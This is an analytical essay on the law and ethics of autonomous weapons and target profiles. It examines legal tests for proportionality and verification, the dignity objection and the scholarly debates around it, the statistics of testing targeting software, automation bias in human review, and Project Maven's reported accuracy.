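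Wounded or surrendering soldiers are even harder to define in a profile, because they may have been lawful targets seconds earlier and may look much the same now. Their status depends on whether they can still defend themselves or have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. The law does not prescribe a single way to surrender. According to research that the ICRC cites, Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder a weapon. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy's lines for help.

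Human soldiers misread such signs too, and the law doesn't require them to do the impossible. But a soldier who is unsure can shout, wait or ask somebody else, while a weapon that only compares sensor data with a profile will strike if the two match. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violating the law. It adds that using large numbers of autonomous weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that no enemy will survive.

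### A system that calculates the law

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers nevertheless propose a hypothetical targeting system that performs the legal tests a commander would. They claim only that a programmer could in principle write the tests, not that anyone could build the system today.

The system follows a commander's planning cycle, from setting goals and choosing targets and weapons to assessing the results. It first lists possible decisions, each combining a target, a weapon and a way of using it. Learned models predict the possible results of each decision and their probabilities. Another learned model scores the results for military advantage (*MA*) and for incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects (*IH*). Weighting these scores by probability gives an expected *MA* and *IH* for each decision.

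Explicit rules then filter the decisions. The proportionality test allows an attack if:

*IH / MA ≤ p*

Here *p* is the most harm per unit of military advantage that does not count as excessive. The minimisation test selects the decision with the lowest ratio of *IH* to *MA*. Another test comes from Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, which says that an attacker who can choose between targets offering a similar military advantage must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. For two targets, Kwik and colleagues write it as:

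*if MA₁ ≈ MA₂ and IH₁ < IH₂, select target 1; otherwise select target 2*

Taken literally, this also selects target 2 whenever the two advantages are not similar, although Article 57(3) states no preference in that case. The error would be easy to correct. Further filters remove decisions that break weapons treaties or fail to meet the commander's goals, and the system ranks the remaining decisions by military advantage. A weapon that will operate only where there are no civilians can skip the tests for civilian harm.

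Suppose the system is considering three plans, with scores on an invented scale, and somebody has set *p* at 0.4:

| Plan | *MA* | *IH* | *IH / MA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb by day | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Small bomb at night | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Wider attack at night | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |

The large bomb fails the proportionality test and the other two plans pass. The minimisation test then selects the wider attack, although it would do twice as much harm as the small bomb. Kwik and colleagues use a ratio because the law allows commanders to reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. But a ratio can favour a more harmful plan because that plan achieves more, and a lawyer might well object that this isn't what minimising harm means.

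A bigger problem is where the numbers come from. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that human commanders do not put figures on military advantage or harm. They propose that annotators score possible results on every relevant value, such as military advantage or the lives of civilians, and that a model trained on these scores then score new results. If the annotators had valued the small bomb's target at 4 instead of 8, the ratio would be 0.5 and the same attack would be illegal, although the rule and the expected harm to civilians would be unchanged. The threshold *p* is also an input, and the paper offers no method for setting it.

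The system must also check that its targets are lawful, which none of the three formulas does. Kwik and colleagues place the test of distinction at the stage when staff collect information about possible targets. They concede that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, though they expect software to be able to tell military from civilian aircraft soon.

The framework divides the system into learned models and explicit rules so that people can see which legal tests a decision has passed. It allows less transparent models for the scoring because the law sets no rigid standard for how a commander assesses advantage or harm. As a result, the readable rules do simple arithmetic, while the most disputed judgements, about how much a bridge or a family's home matters, are made in the models that are hardest to read. The framework is still a useful guide to what a program would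 need. A programmer can write the comparisons in a few lines, but somebody has to supply values that the law does not provide.

### Does the law need a person's judgement?

The legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos argues in *Double Elevation* (2020) that the law of war requires judgement that cannot be reduced to an algorithm. If he is right, better annotators and more data would not fix a framework like this one.

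That view is persuasive when a new situation raises doubts about what a rule means as well as about the facts. Suppose soldiers start surrendering to drones with a gesture that no army has seen before. A model trained on earlier cases will still score the gesture, but somebody has to decide whether it counts as surrender, because the existing labels don't settle that. Proportionality raises a similar difficulty in every attack, because lives and military gains have no common unit.

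Scholars cited in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) disagree about whether this is a limit of present technology or a matter of principle. Diego Mauri thinks objections about machines' inability to assess context are ultimately technological, so advances in machine learning may make them obsolete. Sadjad Soltanzadeh holds that people logically cannot delegate their obligation to respect legal norms to a machine, however much information it has.

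An argument from principle must also hold in the easy cases. If a commander has judged that a certain type of enemy warship is a lawful target, and nothing else is in the area, it is hard to see what further deliberation the law requires when a weapon detects a ship matching that type's signature. Kalpouzos's conclusion is much more convincing where a rule requires weighing unlike things, as the word "excessive" does, or understanding what another person means, as with surrender. Kwik and colleagues nearly concede the point about weighing, since they report that lawyers often describe such assessments as qualitative and subjective.

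### When does an attacker verify a target?

Sari examines a narrower rule, the duty to verify, and divides it into four elements. Attackers must gather information about a possible target and assess its reliability. They must also decide whether the target belongs to a category that the law allows them to attack, which Sari calls legal characterisation. Finally, they must confirm that the person or object about to be struck is the one to which the information and legal characterisation apply, which he calls individuation. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's shorter version of the argument, gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. Knowing that they are military objectives does not tell an attacker whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

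In a planned attack, different people handle these elements at different times. Under NATO's procedures, analysts collect intelligence in a target folder and other staff check its accuracy. The target then goes through a formal legal review, sometimes weeks before the strike. Just before firing, the crew must positively identify the object in front of them as the target in the folder. Sari finds support for this last step in military manuals and court decisions. In 2006, for instance, the Supreme Court of Israel required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of a civilian said to be taking part in hostilities, a requirement an army can meet only for a particular person.

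States disagree about how sure an attacker must be before striking. Norway's manual requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. If an army wrote the Norwegian standard into a profile, with accurate probabilities and a threshold just above 0.5, nearly half of the targets that only just passed would be unlawful. "Reasonable certainty" does not correspond to a specific number. Sari thinks looking for a fixed level is a mistake, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the risk from a misidentification. On that view, a single threshold for every attack would be wrong.

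A person who picks the target herself can complete all four elements before she launches the weapon. She can't do so if an autonomous weapon will pick the target, because there is no particular target to confirm at activation. Sari concludes that nobody can fully fulfil the duty at that point and that the weapon itself has to single out the target. The proportionality assessment also has to wait, since the expected harm depends on where the actual target is and who is near it.

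Sari compares two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. The first, based on the Harpy, flies to an area, circles and searches for radar signals. It compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match, but aborts if the radar stops transmitting. People have already decided that such radars are military objectives, built the library and set how certain a match must be. The weapon gathers information on the spot, assesses the match and picks out the specific radar to attack. Sari considers the weapon's role modest because the signal it detects defines the target category and the weapon strikes as soon as it confirms a match.

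The other configuration is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with automatic target recognition. In standard use, a pilot chooses a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. The manufacturer says that users' own rules determine whether a bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. Sari imagines a similar weapon with a wider task. It searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, ranks the ones it finds, distributes its attack among them and tracks each chosen target until impact. It recognises them by learned features, so its reliability depends on how well those features correspond to the legal category and on whether it keeps tracking the right vehicle. If it also adjusted its own profiles or thresholds as it learned, it would partly redefine the category that people had approved.

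The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without human intervention once activated, so people must make this determination before activating it. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that began when somebody activated the weapon. The user must therefore ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. This is possible only with strict limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of use.

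Sari objects that a weapon comparing sensor data with a profile is already carrying out part of the duty to verify, so technical work for machines cannot be cleanly separated from legal work for people. The ICRC also wants attackers to keep collecting and analysing information until the launch of an attack and, where feasible, during it. If the attack begins at activation, Sari argues, the machine must do this after activation. But a human supervisor could do some of it, and the ICRC wants autonomous weapons to have effective human supervision. Sari's most serious objection is that if people had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, but the ICRC does not hold that all autonomous weapons are unlawful.

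The ICRC could answer that a commander can sometimes judge many possible strikes at once. If she knows that only enemy warships could match the profile in a given stretch of sea, she does not need to know which one the weapon will find. Sari could still say that the weapon has to confirm that it has found one, but the difference between the two positions hardly matters there.

It matters a great deal in a town where army trucks and delivery trucks use the same roads. There the commander can't establish in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, so on the ICRC's view she may not use the weapon. On Sari's view, the law could allow her to leave verification to the weapon if the weapon can verify each target with enough certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. But he thinks people must be involved if they could feasibly verify the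 targets with more certainty, other things being equal. The ICRC similarly says a commander may have to choose another weapon if it would let a person intervene to reduce harm to civilians.

The United States, like the ICRC, places the legal duties on people, and the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* does not require weapons to make legal determinations. As Sari reports, the manual requires attackers to confirm that a person or object is the intended target, and lists checking the reliability of the supporting information as a feasible precaution. Attackers must act on an honest, good-faith belief, not "mere speculation", and they cannot base that belief only on someone being a man of military age. A commander could honestly believe that a weapon would find only enemy vehicles in an area without having ruled out that it would strike anything else. The American standard therefore appears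 to leave more room than the ICRC's for relying on an autonomous weapon.

Whatever the correct view of timing, somebody has to plan for the judgements that arise after the weapon is activated. Sari describes three options. The weapon could return control to a person along with its sensor data, which would slow it down. It could assess proportionality itself, though he says it is widely agreed that current systems cannot do this. Or engineers could program it to disengage whenever an attack would require a legal judgement it cannot make.

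### Profiles of what must not be attacked

A weapon that disengages in this way needs another profile, for the people and things whose presence should stop an attack. The weapon's rule has the form "attack *x* unless *y* is near", where *x* might be a tank and *y* an unarmed person, a school bus or a vehicle marked with a red cross.

Some protected people and places are fairly easy to encode. NATO forces keep a no-strike list of places and other entities they must not attack, and medical services display the red cross so that others will recognise them. But the law defines civilians by exclusion, as people who do not belong to the armed forces, so there is no set of features that all civilians share. Designers can list some signs of civilian life, such as children or a queue outside a bakery, but civilians who show none of these signs will not be classified as protected.

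An "attack unless" rule can therefore shift the burden of proof onto civilians. The presumption of civilian status requires an attacker to find sufficient reason to attack, but a system following this rule attacks if it finds no reason not to. A family in an unmarked pickup would in effect have to prove it was civilian by displaying a sign that the designers had thought of. Fighters might also imitate these signs, and an army that noticed would be tempted to stop trusting them.

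However, an added safeguard need not replace the presumption. If the system must first establish *x* to the standard the law requires, the condition about *y* can only prevent attacks. On the related question of doubt, Sari argues that the presumption determines what must happen when the information is insufficient, not whether a person or a machine applies it. A weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence is below a set level would therefore apply the presumption. He also cites Damian Copeland, who thinks that words such as "doubt" clearly presuppose human thought.

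The logical point about safeguards also holds only if people keep using the weapon in the same places. Suppose a weapon without the safeguard finds 100 matches in a desert and strikes them all, with civilians nearby in two cases. Engineers then add a detector that detects nearby civilians 90 percent of the time, and a commander decides that the weapon is now safe enough to use in a town, where civilians are near 40 of the next 100 matches. The detector stops 36 of those 40 strikes and misses four, so the weapon endangers civilians in twice as many strikes as it did in the desert without the safeguard. The ICRC warns that such technical features do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions.

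Much also depends on what the weapon does when its sensors can't see. If endangering a civilian is nine times as bad as losing a chance to strike, then under Elkan's cost rule the weapon should hold fire whenever the probability that a civilian is nearby exceeds 10 percent. In a town full of smoke, that probability may be far higher, yet a weapon that holds fire only when it detects a civilian would still strike if it detected nobody. Designers could change the rule to "attack *x* only if sensors confirm that no *y* is near", which would put the burden of proof back on the attacker. The change would also rule out many strikes in towns, because a camera can't show who is behind walls.

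## Is it wrong in itself to reduce people to target data?

Most objections to target profiles concern mistakes, and better sensors, better labels or stricter limits on use might prevent many of those. Some critics would object even to a profile that never marked the wrong person, because they think it violates the dignity of the people it marks correctly. Their argument has three premises:

1. A target profile treats a person only as a source of data that may match.
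2. Killing someone on the strength of a match fails to recognise him as a person.
3. That failure wrongs him, even if he is a lawful target and the match is correct.

The dignity argument appeals to opponents of autonomous weapons because it would still hold if the technology improved. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that people who oppose these weapons because they can't tell civilians from combatants seem to accept weapons that can. Rosert and Sauer therefore want opponents to put dignity first.

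A procedure can wrong someone even when its result is correct. A judge who convicts a man by tossing a coin wrongs him even if he is guilty. But a court owes every defendant a hearing, whereas an army may attack enemy soldiers without knowing anything about them as individuals. Defenders of the argument therefore have to explain what attackers owe people they may lawfully kill.

### What does an attacker owe a lawful target?

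The ICRC's answer is mainly about the attacker's intention. The central idea of its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a meeting with independent experts, is that how a person dies matters as well as whether he dies. The report quotes Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who said that people whom machines target "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has chosen only a type of target, an area and a period, so arguably she has not intended any particular killing. Someone who controls a weapon directly can also decide to spare a lawful target, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile.

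In 2018 the ICRC said that these concerns "perhaps" ruled out autonomous weapons that target people. Its position paper, ICRC (2021), recommended that states rule them out, on legal as well as ethical grounds.

In *Machines not targeting people*, another Article 36 podcast (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Richard Moyes mainly objects that a sensor system registers only a pattern of data, so nothing in the process acknowledges that attacker and victim are both human. He thinks this wrongs soldiers as well as civilians. He also has a precautionary reason. Whether the law protects someone can change in a moment, for example when a soldier surrenders, and Moyes thinks people exercise moral judgement precisely when they must deal with that uncertainty. A profile that fixes the categories in advance gives them fewer occasions to do so. He does not claim that existing law already forbids such weapons.

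Maya Brehm, in a 2019 policy note for Article 36, separates "targeting the wrong people" from "targeting people wrongly". Better software might reduce the number of wrong targets, as might clearing everyone else out of the area, but neither would address her objections to how and why an attack falls on a particular person. She thinks a killing must be something a person does for a reason, and that this connection weakens when commanders have only factored the victim into a process beforehand. If nobody can explain why the system marked him, nobody can properly justify the attack or answer for it. The profile may also rely on traits he can't easily change, such as his sex. She raises these concerns about reasons, accountability and justice alongside an objection based on dignity.

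These versions call for different remedies. If the fault lies in the attacker's intention, having a person choose each target would correct it. Moyes's version would also require somebody to see the target as a human being, and Brehm's would require somebody to be able to say why this particular person should die.

### The comparison with artillery and mines

A machine has no duties, so any failure to recognise the victim must be a failure by the people who use it. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller builds on this point in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), arguing that an autonomous weapon only carries out rules people have given it, so whenever it kills, a person has decided to kill.

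Heller then argues that if it is wrong to kill people without considering them individually, much of ordinary warfare is wrong too. A B-52 crew dropping bombs from 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below. Infantry use barrage fire to cover an area instead of aiming at particular targets. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, attacks any submarine within range. States have used such weapons and tactics for decades without significant ethical objection.

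Defenders of the dignity argument can accept this consequence for anti-personnel mines. The ICRC compares mines with autonomous weapons, and Moyes regards the treaty banning anti-personnel mines as a lesson learned. But the treaty is weak evidence that governments have accepted the dignity argument, because campaigners against mines pointed mainly to the people mines killed and maimed, and the ICRC acknowledges that earlier debates about weapons focused on their effects.

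Artillery is a harder case for those who think reducing people to target data is wrong in itself. Someone at least chooses the place and time of an artillery attack, and an observer may be able to stop it if the soldiers there raise a white flag. But nobody considers those soldiers one by one. If failing to consider someone individually is enough to wrong them, an artillery barrage wrongs everyone it kills.

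Schwarz and Renic (2025) defend the distinction in two ways in their reply to Heller, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They say that the AI-enabled weapons that worry critics would identify targets from a much broader set of parameters than the torpedo does, and with much more autonomy. They also say that a soldier who fires at an unseen enemy still understands what it means to kill and can take responsibility for it. Heller had already observed that the commander who activates an autonomous weapon may understand this just as well. Schwarz and Renic doubt that setting up a system beforehand amounts to deciding in the moment. The two do differ, because a sniper can change her mind over something she sees about the man in her sights, and the commander of an unsupervised weapon can't. But neither can the bomber crew. The dignity argument therefore either condemns much accepted warfare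 or shows only that some ways of killing are more respectful than others.

Some critics appeal instead to the victim's experience. Heller discusses Ozlem Ulgen, who cites evidence from drone strikes in Yemen that people care whether a machine or a soldier kills them. Heller answers that humans piloted those drones, so the evidence does not show a specific fear of autonomous weapons, and that somebody under a falling missile can't tell how the attacker selected the target. He says some people might even prefer a machine, because a human killer who could show mercy but refuses adds anguish to the fear of death.

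The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) similarly suggests that violations of dignity would often be invisible in practice. It also reports that some might call dignity too Western and individualistic to support a global ban. China's submissions to the UN expert group included essentially every objection in the ICRC's report except this one. Neither point shows that no wrong occurs, since the man whom the judge convicted by coin toss may never find out, and a government can leave out an argument for many reasons. But an invisible violation would be very hard to prove.

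### Idealised soldiers and idealised machines

Heller also objects that critics compare the machine with an idealized human who perceives accurately, reasons well, keeps anger and fear under control, and reliably does what he intends. Decades of psychological research show that real people fall far short of this, especially in combat. They panic, are overconfident, rely on stereotypes, and notice what confirms their beliefs. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that one study found human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible in Afghanistan.

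Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. He argues that telling soldiers from civilians often requires no insight into anyone's mind. In a war between states, an attacker usually needs only to recognise a uniform.

Schwarz and Renic reply that no critic they know of bases the argument on humans being mostly good. In their view, people made the law of war with flawed human beings in mind, and a machine that cannot understand what a life is worth does not fit into it. Their earlier article concedes that people constantly fail to judge targets properly, but says that autonomous weapons lack even the capacity to judge them properly. This answers the charge that critics idealise soldiers. It is less clear what that capacity is worth to a victim when it goes unused, as when a soldier who is capable of recognising a man as a person panics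 and kills him even though his hands are up.

Schwarz and Renic also accuse Heller of idealising the machine. He cites a Chinese company's figure of 94.78 percent as evidence that software can recognise things as well as people can, but the company's system sorted photographs of consumer products, including clothing. Another of his figures, "nearly 95%" for detecting weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure measures how well a system would recognise soldiers through smoke or from an unfamiliar angle. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform humans an article of faith. That is a fair criticism of Heller's evidence, but their own expectation that these weapons will make war less humane is also a prediction.

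The ICRC thinks it is a mistake to compare humans with machines, because people use autonomous weapons too. In its 2021 paper, it instead compares people who use weapons against targets they choose with people who use autonomous weapons against targets they don't specifically choose. It concludes that autonomous weapons make every difficulty worse. This is the right comparison, but the result probably depends on the weapon and the place, and only evidence from use could show that autonomous weapons are always worse.

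As Heller accepts, this evidence about accuracy cannot refute the dignity argument, whose premises he says people simply accept or reject. But accuracy still matters to whether the weapons should be used, because an act can wrong someone and still be the least bad choice available. Heller quotes Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who considers autonomous weapons evil in themselves, as saying that the case for them would still be strong if they killed fewer noncombatants. Other critics he quotes allow that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override their objection.

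### Does systematic killing weaken restraint?

Renic and Schwarz argue that when classification, calculation and efficiency come to dominate the use of force, the people who carry out the killing lose some of their moral restraint. If they are right, that would matter even to someone who rejects the dignity argument.

Renic and Schwarz take their explanation from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes by which ordinary people come to take part in mass violence. People more readily condone violence when an authority orders or tacitly approves it (authorisation). Once killing becomes a series of procedures, they have fewer occasions to question it (routinisation). And they apply fewer moral rules to victims they no longer regard as human (dehumanisation). Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons encourage all three. Operators may defer to a machine they don't fully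 understand, much as they would to a superior officer. Each person involved handles a small technical task, and the victim appears only as data.

Most of Renic and Schwarz's evidence is historical. In the Second Boer War, British forces measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In the Nazi camps, guards classified prisoners with coloured triangles. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by body count, which rewarded units for killing anyone who might be an enemy. The most recent case is the American drone programme. An intelligence source said analysts stopped using the names of people they were following and thought of them as "selectors". Barack Obama later said the machinery of the programme "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms. Renic and Schwarz also cite research on automation bias. They explicitly deny that using autonomous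 weapons is morally close to genocide.

These cases show that quotas and categories can accompany terrible conduct, but not how much of that conduct the system caused. The Nazi leadership wanted to destroy whole peoples, and the classification served that aim. Renic and Schwarz also chose cases in which systematic killing went badly wrong. A fair test would include armies whose procedures restrained soldiers, and Renic and Schwarz accept that the rules of war also systematise combat. None of their cases involves autonomous weapons. The drone programme is the closest, but they note that dehumanisation there operated mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts of drone use describe intimacy with the target and psychological strain.

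Some of Heller's evidence supports them better than it supports him. To show that human killers don't always feel the gravity of what they do, he quotes a drone pilot who called remote combat "like a video game". The remark fits equally well with the claim that remote, routine killing dulls people's feelings. Heller also cites studies that found less post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat. But one study found even fewer psychiatric symptoms among pilots of crewed aircraft, so working through a screen may not be the cause. Trauma is also a poor measure of restraint. The Israeli officer's remark that Lavender's coldness made the work easier is more direct evidence, but it comes from only one person. The claim is plausible, and an army could test it by recording how often its crews decline to attack as it automates more of their work.

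### Three test cases

Suppose an autonomous weapon detects a uniformed soldier with a rifle in an area without civilians. He is neither wounded nor surrendering, and the weapon kills him. The weapon responded to him only as data, and nobody considered him as an individual, so the premises about data and recognition are both true.

It is much less clear that this wrongs him. The law would allow a sniper to kill him in his sleep because of his uniform. She might have spared him, perhaps because she saw him sitting alone and crying, and the ICRC thinks losing that possibility matters. But a lawful target cannot demand mercy, and soldiers under barrage fire have no such chance either. Someone who thinks that barrage fire wrongs the soldiers it kills can consistently accept all three premises here. Anyone else needs a further reason to think he is wronged, and none of the three versions clearly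 provides one.

If the profile describes a type of military truck and the weapon destroys one with nobody in or near it, the dignity argument does not apply, because the profile does not reduce anyone to data and nobody dies.

A weapon that attacks a truck matching its target profile can also kill the driver, who does not appear in the data. Minor and colleagues deliberately leave vehicles and buildings that contain people to other rules. That makes sense if the wrong lies in encoding a person as a target. But if it lies in killing someone whom nobody has considered, the driver is wronged as much as a soldier targeted directly. Brehm accepts that many of her objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, although she thinks the use of such weapons might be justifiable in limited circumstances. In joint research cited in the ICRC's 2021 paper, the ICRC and SIPRI likewise say that the ethical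 concerns could extend to military vehicles and buildings with people inside. Proposals to ban only the targeting of people therefore need some reason besides the failure to recognise the victim.

In the last case, software gives a man a score of 0.93 for membership of an armed group, and a soldier reads the score and shoots him. The software has treated him only as data, but whether the killing fails to recognise him depends on what the soldier did before firing. If she watched him, considered what else could explain his behaviour and was ready to hold her fire, the score was one piece of information about a person, and the premise about recognition is false. If she fired simply because the number was high enough, she treated him just as an autonomous weapon would have, although she could have done otherwise. The premise then holds, and whether she wronged him is the same disputed question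 as before.

A busy reviewer may have little chance to do better. Schwarz and Renic quote a Bloomberg report on Project Maven that describes people approving as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

The three versions of the argument therefore differ on whether it applies to decision-support systems. The ICRC demands a link between intention and a specific attack. A person who picks out a particular man meets that demand, however little she knows about him, so on this point the ICRC's argument applies only to autonomous weapons. Moyes directs his proposal at weapons that apply force on the basis of sensor data, but his complaint about recognition applies equally to a reviewer who looks only at the score. Brehm's demand for reasons applies most widely, because even a careful soldier can't fully say why she shot a particular man if she relied on a score that nobody can explain.

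In its briefing paper *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), Automated Decision Research, a group that works with the Stop Killer Robots campaign, defines digital dehumanisation as reducing people to data and then using the data for decisions or actions that negatively affect their lives. This definition clearly covers both technologies. But it also covers a bank refusing someone a loan because of a credit score, so it can't explain what is especially wrong with killing.

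The failure of recognition can happen without software. Brehm introduces her worries about algorithms with signature strikes, even though people judged the matches in those strikes.

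## Can anyone check a target profile?

Even people who accept, in principle, killing based on a profile match would still want to know how often the matches are wrong. An army can test a profile before using it, have people review its matches during operations, and investigate afterwards whom it hit. All three checks depend on finding out what the matched person or object really was, which is easy on a test range and often very hard after a strike.

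Much of the public evidence comes from Project Maven, the American programme that began with software for finding objects in drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines drone, radar, satellite and other data on one screen. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the programme, counts more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). In 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which establishes it as a long-term programme across the armed forces.

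### Testing before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare they develop or acquire, to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers reviewing a rifle mostly need to know what the bullet does to a body, but for a weapon with a target profile they also need to know what else matches the profile where the army expects to use it, which they can learn only from engineers' tests.

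These reviews have gaps. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the Protocol does not require it to publish the results. Retraining a model can change what it matches without producing anything that looks like a new weapon, so an army has to decide which updates need another review. Decision-support software may get no legal review, because lawyers disagree about whether software that only suggests targets is a means or method of warfare. But an army that routinely attacks the targets its software suggests has surely adopted a method of warfare, and it would be odd to review its missiles but not that software.

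Suppose engineers run *n* independent trials and the system makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Running 300 trials without an error therefore supports a claim that the error rate is below 1 percent, and supporting a claim that it is below 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 error-free trials. A single error in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6 percent.

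Software can easily label 3,000 pictures, but the trials have to be independent. If the pictures are frames from 30 flights, and the mistakes depend on the light and the ground, the software will tend to label the frames from one flight all correctly or all incorrectly. In the worst case, the engineers have in effect run only 30 trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 10 percent.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose an army wanted to show an error rate below 1 percent for every combination of five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three kinds of camouflage. It would need 300 error-free trials for each of the 60 combinations, or 18,000 in total, and would have to repeat many of them after retraining the model. Even then, the enemy could use a decoy that the tests had not included.

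Results from one set of conditions can carry over badly to another, as the US Air Force found with an experimental targeting program. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson told the news site Defense One that the program had been trained to spot a missile seen at a slant. It did poorly on images from another sensor that showed several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Air Force Times, its accuracy was about 25 percent, but its confidence score was 90 percent. An operator who saw only that score would have had no warning of the errors. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

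Maven's published accuracy figures also vary widely with the surroundings. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a group that records civilian harm from military action, gives a similar figure for desert like western Iraq's, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news summary relaying figures from Manson's book, puts the accuracy of Maven's first models in unfamiliar terrain below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent.

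These numbers are old, and the software in use in 2026 may be much better. A figure of 60 percent for identifying tanks also doesn't show how many trucks the system misidentified as tanks, which matters most to civilians.

Some testing has taken place in war. Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, and the military began using them there in December 2017. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" compared with better-known conflicts. An American commander later said that Ukraine "became our laboratory". Combat supplies realistic conditions that a test range lacks, but testers may not know which objects are actually tanks, as they would on a range. The people living near the fighting also did not agree to be part of a test.

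### Review during use

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have, so the profile was broader than the war required. The Tornado did not send the electronic reply that would have identified it as friendly. The Patriot's crew reviewed the match and fired, but they had about a minute to decide and little other information. Brookings, an American research institute, uses the Patriot's failures in 2003 to show that automation can introduce new kinds of error while reducing human ones.

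Experiments suggest that people often defer to a machine even when they could check it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task with instruments that were always right. Some students also had a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice that was usually correct. When the computer failed to mention an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed the advice about 65 percent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

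*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to targeting. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial pictures labelled as enemies or civilians, then had to remember each label and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent to roughly 50 percent, no better than guessing. They had only a fading memory to rely on, so they had some reason to defer to a machine they took to be competent. Skitka and colleagues' result is more worrying because their participants had the right answer in front of them.

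None of these volunteers was a trained targeting officer, and people respond differently to AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. That fits the better results for West Point cadets and gives some reason to think that training helps, though a short introductory course might make people rely on AI too much.

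More accurate software can also make the reviewer's task harder. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of the objects they were looking for when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. If software is right 99 times in 100, its reviewer also seldom sees a mistake, so she is more likely to overlook one when it occurs.

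The volume of matches adds to the pressure. According to Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military connected it to large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and about 5,000 a day afterwards. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the agency that runs much of the programme, gave a figure of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which included decisions to dismiss targets. Their figures probably measure different things, and none of them counts strikes.

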